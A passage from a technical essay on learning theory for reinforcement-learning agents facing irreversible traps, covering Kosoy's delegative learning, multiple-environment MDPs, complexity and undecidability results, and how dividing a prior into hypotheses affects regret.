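Two made-up examples show why the condition needs its qualifications about when a policy takes a trap and how much value it loses. In the first, a policy earns reward 1 at every step until it jumps off a cliff at step 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 it jumps at step 10,000, and its regret is about $2\times10^{-44}$. The policy is certain to take a trap, but so late that it loses almost no value.

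In the other example, an agent can wait, which earns 0, or stop. If it stops after n waits, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/(n+1) at every step from then on. Whenever the agent stops, a sufficiently patient agent would have done better to wait longer, so every stop is a trap under the definition with γ going to 1. Never stopping earns nothing. A family of policies that stops after N waits has regret of at most N(1−γ) + 1/(N+1), which goes to 0 if N grows like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. This family learns the environment even though it takes a trap with probability 1 at every γ, because the loss from the trap shrinks as γ goes to 1.

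In finite Markov decision processes, the complication about lost value disappears. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* uses the fact that the optimal values are rational functions of γ when γ is close to 1. Each gap therefore either approaches a positive constant or shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. The essay treats an action as catastrophic if it loses value "to zeroth order in the interest rate" (1 − γ). With finitely many states and actions, the smallest of the positive constants is positive, so a single ε covers all the traps.

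### A door with a label

The expectation in the identity is over the histories that π produces in μ. Joint trap avoidance therefore requires π to avoid the traps of each hypothesis μ on histories that are likely when μ is true. On histories that are very unlikely in μ, π can take actions that lead to those traps while adding almost nothing to its regret in μ.

As an illustration (not a published result), return to the room where the agent earns 1/2 per step and the door leads either to reward 1 forever (call it a garden) or to reward 0 forever (a pit). This time the door has a truthful label, and reading it takes one step that earns nothing. Three policies then have these regrets:

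| Policy | Regret in the garden world | Regret in the pit world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the door at once | 0 | 1/2 |
| Never open the door | 1/2 | 0 |
| Read the label, open only if it says "garden" | 1 − γ | (1 − γ)/2 |

The policy that reads the label learns both worlds. In the garden world it opens the door, although opening the door is a trap in the pit world. This is safe because it does so only after seeing a label that cannot occur in the pit world. A policy that avoids every action that is a trap under at least one hypothesis, whatever the evidence, stays in the room forever and has a regret of 1/2 in the garden world at every γ.

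The label helps only because it is accurate in every world in the class. Adding a third world, where the label reads "garden" but the door leads to the pit, makes the class unlearnable. The agent cannot distinguish this world from the garden world until it opens the door. Being more willing to open it lowers the agent's regret in the garden world but raises it in the new one. For any policy, the two regrets add up to at least 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4.

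A label that is usually right is also not enough. Suppose the label was misprinted with probability 0.1, so rereading it gives the same answer. An agent that trusts the label opens the door in the pit world one time in ten, and its regret there approaches 0.05. It has the same problem in the garden world, where it stays in the room one time in ten. No policy does better in both worlds, because the two regrets add up to at least 0.1. The chance of a fatal error has to go to 0 as γ goes to 1. The agent could achieve this by collecting independent readings, if they were available, and taking more of them at higher γ.

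In Kosoy's 2019 algorithm, the agent begins with N equally likely hypotheses and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and an advisor who always avoids its traps. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

The agent deletes a hypothesis from the list when its probability falls below a threshold η, after which the hypothesis can no longer block any action. Without deletions, a hypothesis under which the observed data are very unlikely but not impossible could keep blocking an action the agent needs.

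However, the agent may delete the true hypothesis, with probability at most (N − 1)η when averaged over which hypothesis is true. In the regret bound, η shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, so this risk vanishes as γ goes to 1, but slowly. Cutting η to a tenth requires a horizon 10,000 times as long.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Even if every pair of hypotheses has a policy that avoids the traps of both, there may be no single policy that avoids the traps of all of them. In the three-button class from earlier, where button i is fatal only in world i, any two worlds share a safe button, but every policy has a regret of at least 1/3 in some world. Choosing a button uniformly at random gives a regret of exactly 1/3 in each world, so 1/3 is the best possible worst-case regret.

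The same construction, again only an illustration, works with n buttons and n worlds. Any n − 1 of the worlds have a safe button in common, but the best worst-case regret over all n is 1/n. So checking groups of some fixed size is not enough either. For countable classes, checking all the finite subsets is enough, by the theorem proved earlier. With a thousand buttons, the best worst-case regret is 0.001, which may be acceptable in practice, but it does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

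The difficulty disappears when there are infinitely many choices. Suppose the agent types a whole number on a keypad, and in world i the number i leads to reward 0 forever while every other number leads to reward 1 forever. The agent can pick at random among the first m numbers, with m close to 1/(1−γ). Its chance of typing the fatal number is then at most 1/m, and typing takes about $\log_2 m$ key presses, each of which adds at most 1 − γ to the regret. At γ = 0.999 the regret is at most about 0.012 in every world, and it goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, so this class is even uniformly learnable. At each γ the agent might still type the fatal number in some worlds, but joint trap avoidance only requires the chance of this to go to 0 as γ goes to 1.

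What has to hold at each point can be stated more generally. Take a history h at step t where the agent has k actions, and a set S of hypotheses under each of which the policy reaches h with probability at least q. Suppose each of the k actions costs at least c under some member of S. The policy takes at least one of them with probability 1/k or more, so its regret under some member of S is at least

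$$\gamma^t\,\frac{qc}{k}.$$

If q and c stay above fixed positive numbers as γ goes to 1, the family does not learn the class. So when a likely history leaves several hypotheses possible, the agent needs an action that is safe under all of them. In the room with the truthful label, that action is reading the label. The three-button class has no such action, and checking the worlds in pairs does not reveal this because all three are still possible when the agent has to choose.

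### When one world's best policy is fatal in another

A stronger condition is that the optimal policy for each hypothesis avoids the traps of every other hypothesis. An agent could then follow one optimal policy after another without entering a trap, but learnability does not require this condition.

In another made-up example, an agent has to get to the top of a building with two lifts and a staircase. One lift has a frayed cable, and the two worlds differ in which lift it is. The sound lift gives reward 1 at every step, the frayed one gives 0 forever, and the stairs give 0 for ten steps and then 1 forever. The optimal policy in each world takes the lift that is frayed in the other. Taking the stairs has regret $1-\gamma^{10}$ in both worlds, which is about 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.9999. The class is therefore learnable, even if the agent never finds out which lift was safe.

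*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the heuristic that a class is learnable if no mistake made in a short time does too much harm in any of its environments. The lifts show that a class can also be learnable when such harmful mistakes exist, as long as the agent can avoid them.

The room with the truthful label fails the stronger demand as well, because the best policy for the garden world opens the door without reading. Reading is not optimal in either world, since an agent that knew where the door led would not need the label. So an agent that only takes actions that are optimal under some hypothesis, as Thompson sampling does, will never read it. If Thompson sampling starts with equal beliefs in the two worlds, it has a 1/2 chance of drawing the garden world and opening the door at once, so its regret in the pit world is at least 1/4 at every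 γ.

A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs does read the label if it is patient enough. Reading first has an average value of 3γ/4, which is higher than the 1/2 for opening the door at once or staying in the room forever when γ is above 2/3. Like Thompson sampling, Kosoy's algorithm draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but the test for safe actions stops it from opening the door while the pit world is still on its list.

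### What trap avoidance secures

For a finite Markov decision process, let $V^0(s)$ be the limit of the best attainable value from state s as γ goes to 1. Kosoy also shows that if an agent avoids traps by taking only safe actions, $V^0$ stays the same on average from one step to the next, so the agent's long-run prospects do not deteriorate.

For such an agent, episodic regret is a good approximation of true regret, although in general it overlooks permanent damage. It is calculated over episodes of T steps. The shortfall in each episode is the difference between what the best policy would have earned from the same starting state and what the agent earned. The agent's true regret exceeds the discounted average of these shortfalls by at most 2𝔱/T, where 𝔱 is the quantity in Kosoy's estimate that measures how much harm a non-fatal error can do. With 𝔱 = 5 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the excess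 is at most 0.01.

The shortfalls can still be large. In the garden world, an agent that never opens the door falls into no trap, and at every step it could still open the door and get reward 1 forever. But it earns 1/2 in every episode, because it never takes the one step that would let it learn the door is safe.

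## Gathering enough information without risk

The agent that never opens the garden door avoids every trap but still has a regret of 1/2. It could have avoided this regret by reading a truthful label. Now suppose the room has two unmarked doors, one leading to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and the agent again earns 1/2 for each step it stays. The two hypotheses differ only in which door leads to reward 1.

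Waiting is never a trap. It delays the good door by one step and earns 1/2 in the meantime, so its gap is (1−γ)/2, which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. But an agent that waits forever loses this much at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is exactly 1/2.

No policy does better under both hypotheses. Suppose the agent stays for τ steps and then opens a door. Until then, it cannot tell the hypotheses apart. Staying earns $(1-\gamma^\tau)/2$ under each hypothesis, and the door adds $\gamma^\tau$ under one and nothing under the other. The two values therefore add up to 1 for any τ and either door. Since the best policy has value 1 under each hypothesis, the two regrets also add up to 1. The class is therefore unlearnable, even though the agent can avoid its traps by staying forever.

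### Inspecting the doors

Now give the agent one more action, inspecting, which earns 0 and names one of the doors. It names the good door with probability 0.6, independently each time. If the agent inspects n times and then opens the door named more often, its regret is at most

$$n(1-\gamma)+e^{-0.02n}.$$

This is the same bound as for studying in the two-button worlds, where the amount of study grew like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Much slower growth is enough. With n = 50 ln(1/(1−γ)), the second term equals 1−γ, and the whole bound goes to 0:

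| γ | Inspections | Regret is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 346 | 0.35 |
| 0.9999 | 461 | 0.046 |
| 0.99999 | 576 | 0.0058 |
| 0.999999 | 691 | 0.0007 |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grows a thousandfold while the number of inspections only doubles.

The agent has to inspect more as γ rises because its chance of error is never 0. Some kinds of evidence instead let it become certain. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two card games. In one, someone has removed a card from a standard deck, and the player has to name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, but it gets only one guess. It can keep drawing until it has seen all 51 remaining cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then name the missing one. If a correct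 guess gives reward 1 forever and everything else gives 0, the same policy learns all 52 hypotheses at every γ.

In the other game, the deck contains a duplicate of one card, and the player has to name that card. No draw rules out any card, so the player can only draw many times and guess the one that came up most often. About 2,700 draws are enough to make a wrong guess less than 1% likely, but no number of draws makes it impossible. Learning this class requires a policy family that draws for longer as γ rises, as in the room with the doors.

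### Limited and dangerous inspections

Suppose the inspections stop giving information after the hundredth. An agent that follows the majority of the 100 inspections, breaking ties with a coin toss, picks the wrong door with probability 0.022. Hoeffding's bound of 0.135 is far from tight here. As γ goes to 1, the loss from inspecting vanishes and the regret approaches 0.022.

No other policy can improve on this under both hypotheses. Suppose the agent gets all 100 results at the start, without losing any reward. Each possible list of results has probability x under one hypothesis and y under the other. For each list, opening a door at once adds x or y to the sum of the two regrets, waiting forever adds the average of x and y, and opening a door after a wait adds something in between. The sum of the regrets is therefore at least the total, over all possible lists, of the smaller of x and y,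 which is 0.044. So the regret is at least 0.022 under one of the hypotheses, however patient the agent is.

The class is therefore unlearnable, but only narrowly, and it would still be unlearnable with 1,000 inspections, when the remaining regret would be at most about two in a billion. Unlearnability may make no noticeable difference to an agent with a limited horizon. At γ = 0.9999, an agent that uses its 100 inspections and then opens a door has a regret of about 0.032, which is lower than the bound of 0.046 for the 461 inspections in the table.

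Information can also be unlimited but dangerous to gather. Suppose the agent can inspect as often as it likes, but each inspection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the floor, which leaves the agent with reward 0 forever. Inspecting is then a trap with a gap of about 0.001. An agent that never inspects learns nothing about the doors, but inspecting carries a risk that doesn't shrink as γ goes to 1. A sensible compromise is to stop once one door has 11 more votes than the other. Even then, the regret stays at about 6%, mostly because the floor may break.

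### A sufficient condition

These rooms suggest a condition for learnability with one requirement about safety and another about information. Let H be a finite class. Suppose that for every ε > 0 there is a way of exploring for some number N of steps, followed by a rule that picks a policy for the rest of time on the basis of what the agent has seen. N may depend on ε but not on γ. Suppose also that for every μ in H, once γ is close enough to 1:

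- exploring loses almost no attainable value, meaning that $V_\mu^*(h_0)-\mathbb{E}_\mu[V_\mu^*(h_N)]\le\varepsilon$;
- with probability at least 1 − ε, the chosen policy has a value in μ within ε of $V_\mu^*(h_N)$.

Then H is learnable.

For the proof, fix ε and ignore whatever the agent earns while exploring, which can only make its regret look worse. Its value in μ is then at least $\gamma^N$ times the expected value of the chosen policy. That policy falls short of $V_\mu^*(h_N)$ by at most ε if the choice is good, and by at most 1 if the choice is bad, which happens with probability at most ε. The expected shortfall is at most 2ε. Exploration lost at most another ε, so the agent's value is at least

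$$\gamma^N\left(V_\mu^*(h_0)-3\varepsilon\right),$$

and its regret is at most

$$N(1-\gamma)+3\varepsilon.$$

Finally, we let ε shrink as γ rises, as in the proof about finite subsets. For each γ, we set ε = 1/k, where k is the largest whole number at most 1/(1−γ) for which the two requirements hold in every member of H and N(1−γ) ≤ 1/k. The regret is at most 4/k. Because H is finite, k grows without limit as γ goes to 1, so the regret goes to 0.

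In the room with unlimited, harmless inspections, exploration loses no attainable value because the good door is still there afterwards. For ε = 0.01, 231 inspections make the choice reliable enough. If the agent is limited to 100 inspections, its choice is not reliable enough for small ε. With the weak floor, the two requirements conflict because more inspections improve the choice but lose more attainable value.

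The condition covers classes that recoverability excludes, since an agent that opens the wrong door cannot recover. The theorem doesn't show the converse, that every learnable finite class allows a bounded period of exploration like this.

### Telling apart only what matters

The condition does not require the agent to find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent is also unsure whether the room behind the bad door is red or blue. There are now four hypotheses, and the agent can learn the colour only by entering the room, which it could then never leave. But the colour does not affect what the agent should do, so a majority vote has the same regret as before.

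Hypotheses don't always divide into separate groups by the behaviour they require. For example, we can add a third hypothesis to the original two, under which both doors are good and each inspection is equally likely to name either door. The third hypothesis shares a good policy with each of the original two, although those two share none with each other. A majority vote distinguishes the original two, and under the third its result is arbitrary but harmless because both doors are good.

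*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives a medical example. Doctors want one treatment guideline for two populations of patients who respond differently to the same drugs, and they may have no test to tell the populations apart. The guideline can adapt to how a patient reacts, but it must lead to recovery in both populations, with or without a diagnosis. The paper's model is a finite list of decision processes with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The controller knows the list but not which process it is in.

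For this model, Chatterjee and colleagues prove a lemma that puts the idea of separating groups into numbers. Suppose there is a region where the agent can move around for as long as it likes under every hypothesis, and suppose some transition within the region has one probability under the hypotheses in group 1 and other probabilities under those in group 2. The agent can then try that transition N times, compare the observed frequency with the predicted ones, and switch to a strategy designed for the group that fits. Under every hypothesis, its chance of success is at least 1 − ε times what the right group's strategy would have achieved from the start. The number of trials is

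$$N=\frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\eta^2},$$

rounded up, where η is the smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same transition. In the room with the doors, an inspection names the left door with probability 0.6 or 0.4, so η = 0.2 and N = 50 ln(1/ε). Setting ε = 1−γ gives the number of inspections used above. If the inspections were right only 51% of the time, η would be 0.02 and the agent would need a hundred times as many.

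Another of their examples shows that an agent can learn from failing at something harmless. In a version with numbers, a room has a bell and a hatch. Under one hypothesis, each ring of the bell has a 10% chance of bringing reward 1 forever, and the hatch is fatal. Under the other, the bell does nothing and the hatch leads to reward 1 forever. The agent can ring 100 times and, if nothing has happened, climb through the hatch. If the first hypothesis is true, the chance that it reaches the hatch is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. With many hypotheses, the agent may have to rule them out in a particular order, since an attempt that is harmless under some may be fatal under others. Chatterjee and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding this order.

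### Checking a finite class

It is easy to see whether safe exploration provides enough information in a small room, but it can be extremely hard for longer lists of larger environments. Kosoy has stated that deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method. She gave no proof, and none seems to have appeared since under that description, but one follows from work on Raskin and Sankur's model.

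The satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem, is to decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables makes all m clauses true, where a clause is a condition such as "a or not b". Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, turn formulas into lists of environments, with one environment for each clause. In a simplified version of their construction, the agent sets the variables one after another. In the environment for a given clause, the first setting that makes the clause true leads to reward 1 forever. If the agent has set all the variables and the clause is still false, it gets 0 forever.

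If some setting satisfies every clause, the agent can use it and have regret of at most n(1−γ) under every hypothesis. If none does, anything the agent does fails under at least one of the m hypotheses. The agent observes nothing that would help it choose until it wins, so its probabilities of failure under the m hypotheses add up to at least 1. Its regret under some hypothesis therefore stays at 1/m or more as γ goes to 1. So the class is learnable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Any non-dogmatic prior on a finite class is learnable exactly when the class is, so checking priors is just as hard.

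For example, with two variables, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true, but any three of them can. Any three of the four hypotheses therefore form a learnable class, but with all four, the worst-case regret cannot go below 1/4 in the limit. Finding a policy that is safe under every hypothesis is hard even when information plays no part.

The same construction shows that even approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour is hard. If all m hypotheses are equally likely, the best policy's average regret goes to 0 when the formula is satisfiable and stays at 1/m or more when it isn't. A fast method that always came much closer than 1/m to the best average value would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. Kosoy likewise reports in *Computational complexity of RL with traps* that approximating Bayes-optimality is NP-hard even in deterministic environments,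 with a limit on accuracy of at least the order of 1/m. Without traps, she notes, a version of Thompson sampling achieves asymptotic Bayes-optimality in polynomial time when the prior is an explicit list of small decision processes, a guarantee it loses when there are traps.

When chance sets some of the variables, the agent also has to respond to their values. In an example from van der Vegt and colleagues, chance sets x, the agent then sets y, and the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y", so the agent has to set y to the opposite of x. In longer games it needs a good reply to every sequence of chance events. van der Vegt and colleagues prove that deciding whether one policy can win with certainty in every listed environment is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that this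 is harder than satisfiability. Even writing down a winning policy can be impractical. In one family of examples with 2n environments, every winning policy needs at least $2^n$ states of memory, so 40 environments require more than a million states.

Requiring certainty is stricter than requiring learnability, as the duplicate card shows. Chatterjee and colleagues answer a question closer to learnability: for every ε > 0, is there a strategy that reaches a target with probability at least 1 − ε in every listed environment? Suppose the target gives reward 1 forever, everything before it gives 0, and the agent could reach the target with certainty in each environment on its own. Then the answer is yes exactly when the class is learnable. If a strategy very probably reaches the target, it very probably does so within some finite number of steps, and a patient enough agent loses little by taking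 them. Conversely, a policy's value is never higher than its chance of reaching the target, so if regret goes to 0, that chance goes to 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this problem is also PSPACE-complete, but that it takes only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed, which extends Raskin and Sankur's result for two environments. Their algorithm's running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states, and each additional hypothesis multiplies it by about four. Ten hypotheses multiply it by about a million, and thirty by about $10^{18}$. Checking a few detailed hypotheses is therefore much more practical than checking many crude ones. These upper bounds apply to reaching a target and similar goals, while the hardness result also applies to any larger family of problems that includes them.

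Deciding whether regret can be kept below a particular level can be harder than deciding whether it can go to 0. Raskin and Sankur show that even with only two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether one strategy can reach a target with at least a given probability in each. So for two large environments, there is a fast algorithm for deciding whether the chance of failure can be made arbitrarily small, but probably none for deciding whether it can be kept below, say, 2%.

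Kosoy responds to the hardness by looking for special kinds of learnable prior that are easy to recognize. One example is her "expanding safety envelope", in which the agent starts from actions it already knows to be safe.

### Classes whose learnability the axioms do not settle

For some infinite classes, even unlimited computing power would not help. Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, study bandit problems, in which the agent chooses among arms with fixed rewards. Every arm stays available, so none is a trap, and the only difficulty is finding a good one. Hanneke and Yang call a class of reward functions learnable if, for every ε, some fixed number of pulls suffices to find an arm whose expected reward is within ε of the best, whichever function in the class is true. They prove that this is equivalent to a single sublinear regret bound for the whole class,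 so it corresponds to uniform learnability.

Hanneke and Yang's main theorem describes a class, with one arm for every real number, whose learnability is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it can be consistently extended either with axioms that make the class learnable or with axioms that make it unlearnable. The proof builds on an earlier undecidability result by Ben-David and colleagues for a problem in which a learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution and must pick a function with a nearly maximal average. Hanneke and Yang encode the samples in the exact rewards of some arms and the possible answers in other arms, so a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other.

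This construction needs infinitely many arms, whereas the agents discussed so far choose from a finite set of actions at each step. It also needs rewards without noise, since the agent reads information off their exact values. Hanneke and Yang asked whether noise would make a simple answer possible. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, show that it does. They require the agent to cope with any noise that leaves each arm's average reward f(x) unchanged and keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Let p be a probability distribution over arms, and define

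$$v_\alpha=\sup_p\,\inf_f\,\Pr_{x\sim p}\left[f(x)\ge\sup f-\alpha\right].$$

The quantity $v_\alpha$ is the highest probability of picking an arm within α of the best that a blind random guess can guarantee, whichever function is true. The class is learnable with arbitrary noise exactly when $v_\alpha > 0$ for every α between 0 and 1.

If blind guessing has a positive chance of success, the agent can draw enough arms to make it likely that a good one is among them, pull each many times and keep the one with the best average. For the converse, suppose some algorithm succeeds after T pulls with probability at least 1 − δ. The noise may make every reward 0 or 1. If we run the algorithm without a bandit and answer each pull with a fair coin toss, then with probability $2^{-T}$ all the tosses match the rewards that the real arms would have given. The algorithm therefore picks a good arm with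 probability at least $(1-\delta)2^{-T}$. This procedure uses no information about the true function, so it is a blind guess with a positive chance of success.

With K arms and no restriction on their average rewards, $v_\alpha$ is 1/K, so the class is learnable. Suppose instead that there is one arm for each whole number, and that exactly one gives reward 1 while the rest give 0. Any distribution over the arms gives some of them arbitrarily little probability, so $v_\alpha$ is 0 and no fixed number of pulls is enough for the whole class. But if the k-th arm is the rewarding one, an agent that tries the arms in order finds it after k pulls, with regret at most k(1−γ). The class is therefore learnable but not uniformly learnable, like the locks of every length.

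## How the division of uncertainty into hypotheses changes the result

An agent that faces the two buttons cannot find out in time which one is good, so the pair of worlds X and Y is unlearnable. Suppose a single world, Z, replaces the pair, and in Z a hidden toss of a fair coin has already decided which button is good. An agent that gave X and Y equal probability still has the same prospects. Whichever button it presses, it gets reward 1 forever with probability 1/2 and reward 0 forever otherwise. It could not tell from any observation whether it is in Z or has an even chance of being in X or Y.

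Yet in Z neither button is a trap. The best attainable value before the first press is 1/2, and each button has an expected value of 1/2, so both have a gap of 0. Every policy is optimal, and the class containing only Z is learnable. Kosoy concludes that whether an action is a trap depends both on the prior taken as one mixed environment and on which uncertainty we place between hypotheses, as the agent's ignorance, and which we place inside them, as chance in the world.

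### Regret before and after merging

Let ζ be the prior, h a hypothesis, ρ(h) the environment it describes and V(μ) the best attainable value in an environment μ. The mixture ζ* is the environment we get by drawing h from ζ once and then running ρ(h). As the history grows, the hypotheses that predicted it gain weight in the mixture. If the agent presses A and gets reward 1, the mixture of X and Y predicts reward 1 at every later step, because only X is still possible. Averaging the predictions of X and Y afresh at each step would instead describe an environment where a new coin toss chooses between X and Y every time.

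A policy's average value under the prior is the same as its value in ζ*, so the best average value is V(ζ*). The lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can achieve is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\left[V(\rho(h))\right]-V(\zeta^*).$$

The second term depends only on the mixture, but the first depends on how we divide the mixture into hypotheses. Three divisions of Z give these results:

| Equally likely hypotheses | Average of their best values | Best value of the mixture | Minimal Bayesian regret |
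| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A is good; only B is good | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A coin decides which button is good | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both buttons are good; both are bad | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last division produces the same mixture because each button still gives a reward with probability 1/2 and only the first press counts. It differs from the division into X and Y only in what the unpressed button would have done.

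Merging hypotheses never raises the minimal Bayesian regret, since one policy for several worlds cannot do better on average than a separate best policy for each. But merging does not always remove the traps. If the coin favours A with probability 0.6, pressing B in the merged world has a gap of 0.2, so B is still a trap. The merged class is learnable because the agent knows the odds and can press A.

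### Merging everything

This leads to a serious objection to learnability as a standard. Any countable class can be merged into one environment by giving each member a positive weight. The Bayes-optimal policy for those weights is the best policy for the mixture, so its regret there is 0 at every γ. Any countable class therefore becomes learnable once merged, including AIXI's class of all computable environments, and AIXI has no regret in its own mixture.

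Learnability alone shows nothing about safety. Suppose one of a thousand buttons leads to reward 1 forever and the rest lead to reward 0 forever. If we treat the position of the good button as chance, even the best policy has to guess, so the best attainable value is 0.001. Every policy then has regret 0, although the agent gets reward 0 forever 999 times out of 1,000.

Merging X and Y also requires a prior, which the definition of learnability otherwise does not need. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce a different environment from weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The equivalence between Bayesian and member-by-member learnability holds within whichever division we choose, so it does not help us choose one.

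The way we divide the mixture into hypotheses doesn't change a policy's average value or its chance of ending up in hell. A claim that a learning agent is safe therefore has to include these figures, or at least the best attainable value under each hypothesis, as well as a bound on regret.

### What the learnable divisions reveal

When a prior is unlearnable, its mixture typically has many other divisions that are learnable. Kosoy proposes to treat each of these as a description of some information that the agent can learn. By the formula above, a division is learnable exactly when the average of its hypotheses' best values approaches the best value of the mixture as γ goes to 1.

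To illustrate this, suppose the good button leads to a room with two levers. One lever gives reward 1 at each pull and the other gives nothing. The bad button leads to reward 0 forever, and the first press itself earns nothing. The good button and the good lever are independent, each with even odds. At γ = 0.99 the best value of the mixture is 0.4925, and we can divide it in four ways:

| What each hypothesis specifies | Average best value | Minimal Bayesian regret |
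| --- | --- | --- |
| The good button and the good lever | 0.9900 | 0.4975 |
| The good button | 0.9851 | 0.4925 |
| The good lever | 0.4950 | 0.0025 |
| Neither | 0.4925 | 0 |

As γ goes to 1, the regret approaches 1/2 in the first two rows and 0 in the third. So the agent can learn which lever is good, in the sense of coming to do as well as if it had known from the start, but it can't learn which button is good in that sense. It discovers which button was good only after pressing one. If it lands in hell, it never finds out which lever is good, but the lever makes no difference there.

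The loss of 0.0025 arises because, in a quarter of cases, the agent tries the wrong lever once. Kosoy wants to keep this kind of measurement for priors with traps, because it makes sense to ask how much experience an agent needs even if its computing power is unlimited. However, a division can also be learnable because knowing which hypothesis is true is useless. For example, "both buttons are good" and "both are bad" form a learnable pair only because the agent should act the same way whichever is true.

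A similar problem arises in statistics for an observer who only watches. *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1997) considers a coin that is tossed forever and whose bias is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The hypotheses could be the possible biases, the possible infinite sequences of heads and tails, or a single hypothesis covering the whole process. The paper calls a division learnable if an observer who has watched for long enough makes nearly the same predictions as someone who knows the true hypothesis. The division into biases is learnable, and the single hypothesis is trivially so. The division into sequences is not learnable, because no amount of watching reveals the next toss.

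To rule out the single hypothesis, Jackson and colleagues also require each hypothesis to follow a pattern, meaning that past observations barely help someone who already knows the hypothesis to predict the distant future. Dividing the uncertainty by the coin's bias meets both requirements. If an agent earns 1 for each toss it guesses correctly, the best value for each hypothesis averages 3/4 when the hypotheses are biases and 1 when they are sequences. The best value for the mixture approaches 3/4 as γ goes to 1, so the minimal regret goes to 0 for the biases and to 1/4 for the sequences.

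Their theorem covers processes in which, after enough observation, short-run events have almost no bearing on the distant future. For these processes, a division that meets both requirements exists and is essentially unique. This result does not carry over to agents that act, so it does not answer the objection about merging. The two buttons show why. If the agent always presses A, its rewards are all ones or all zeros, and the division given by the theorem is into these two cases. Worlds X and Y match that division, but so do the worlds "both good" and "both bad". An agent that can choose its button can learn the second pair but not the first. The pairs differ in what B would have done, which an agent that always presses A never observes.

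### Chance and ignorance

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses "epistemic" for uncertainty about which hypothesis is true and "aleatoric" for the randomness within a hypothesis. Sublinear Bayesian regret means the agent eventually learns all the epistemic information it needs. We do not expect it to learn the aleatoric information, only to do well on average over it.

Elsewhere in machine learning these terms are less precise. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing discussions are incoherent and that researchers use two words for too many different quantities. Researchers commonly call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it. The uncertainty about the two buttons is epistemic in this sense, because a single press removes it. But the agent gets that data too late to use it, so an agent may be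 unable to learn in the sense of regret even when more data would reduce its uncertainty.

Kosoy's own reason for looking for a dividing line comes from passwords. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in a program roughly halves its probability. A short program template has $2^n$ versions, each with a different n-bit string written into it. If the template is m bits long, these versions together have a probability of about $2^{-m}$, which can be substantial however large n is. Ordinary regret compares the agent with a rival that knows both the template and the string. Kosoy proposes grouping the versions into one hypothesis, so that the rival knows only the template.

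For each n, all locks with n-bit passwords can be merged into one hypothesis with a random password. All untried passwords are then equally likely, so the agent's earlier search, which tries each password at most once, is the best policy for every length. Its regret is 0 under every merged hypothesis at every γ, although the class was not uniformly learnable before merging. The agent doesn't open any lock sooner than before, but its regret no longer includes the reward lost by failing to guess a random password.

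### Sophistication

To separate structure from random detail in general, Kosoy turns to sophistication, a notion from algorithmic information theory. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints a string x. We can also describe x by a program p together with an input y, where p halts on every input and prints x when given y. We allow only descriptions that are nearly as short as possible:

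$$|p|+|y|\le K(x)+c,$$

where c is a small allowance. The length of the shortest such p is the c-sophistication of x. The program p holds the structure and y holds the random detail.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, discuss a string of n random bits followed by n zeros. A short program can take the random bits as input, print them and add the same number of zeros, so nearly all of the description is input. According to *Meaningful Information*, a typical sequence of fair coin tosses has a sophistication of about 0, while some other strings contain almost no random detail and are their own simplest explanation.

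Applied to a description of an environment, p would be the hypothesis and y would be chance. Kosoy hopes for a bound on total regret over T steps of the form

$$P^{\alpha}\,2^{\eta(K+c-P)}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here P is the environment's sophistication, c is the allowance, η is a constant, and the other symbols are as in the bound that the password game ruled out. For the password game, P is small and the exponent is about ηn, which leaves room for a search through exponentially many passwords. Since regret in that game is still close to T after $T=2^n$ steps, η + δ has to be at least 1. For an environment that is nearly all structure, P is close to K and the bound grows only polynomially with K. So far this is a hope and not a theorem.

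### How far sophistication answers the objection

A fixed rule for dividing a prior would at least prevent anyone from making a class learnable by redescribing it. But sophistication as defined above may merge far too much. Let p₀ be a program that treats its input as a program, runs it for at most $2^{2^m}$ steps, where m is the length of the input, and prints the result. p₀ is short, and the time limit ensures that it halts on every input. If the shortest program for x finishes within the limit, then p₀ with that program as its input is a nearly optimal description of x, as long as c is at least the length of p₀. So the sophistication of x is at most the length of p₀.

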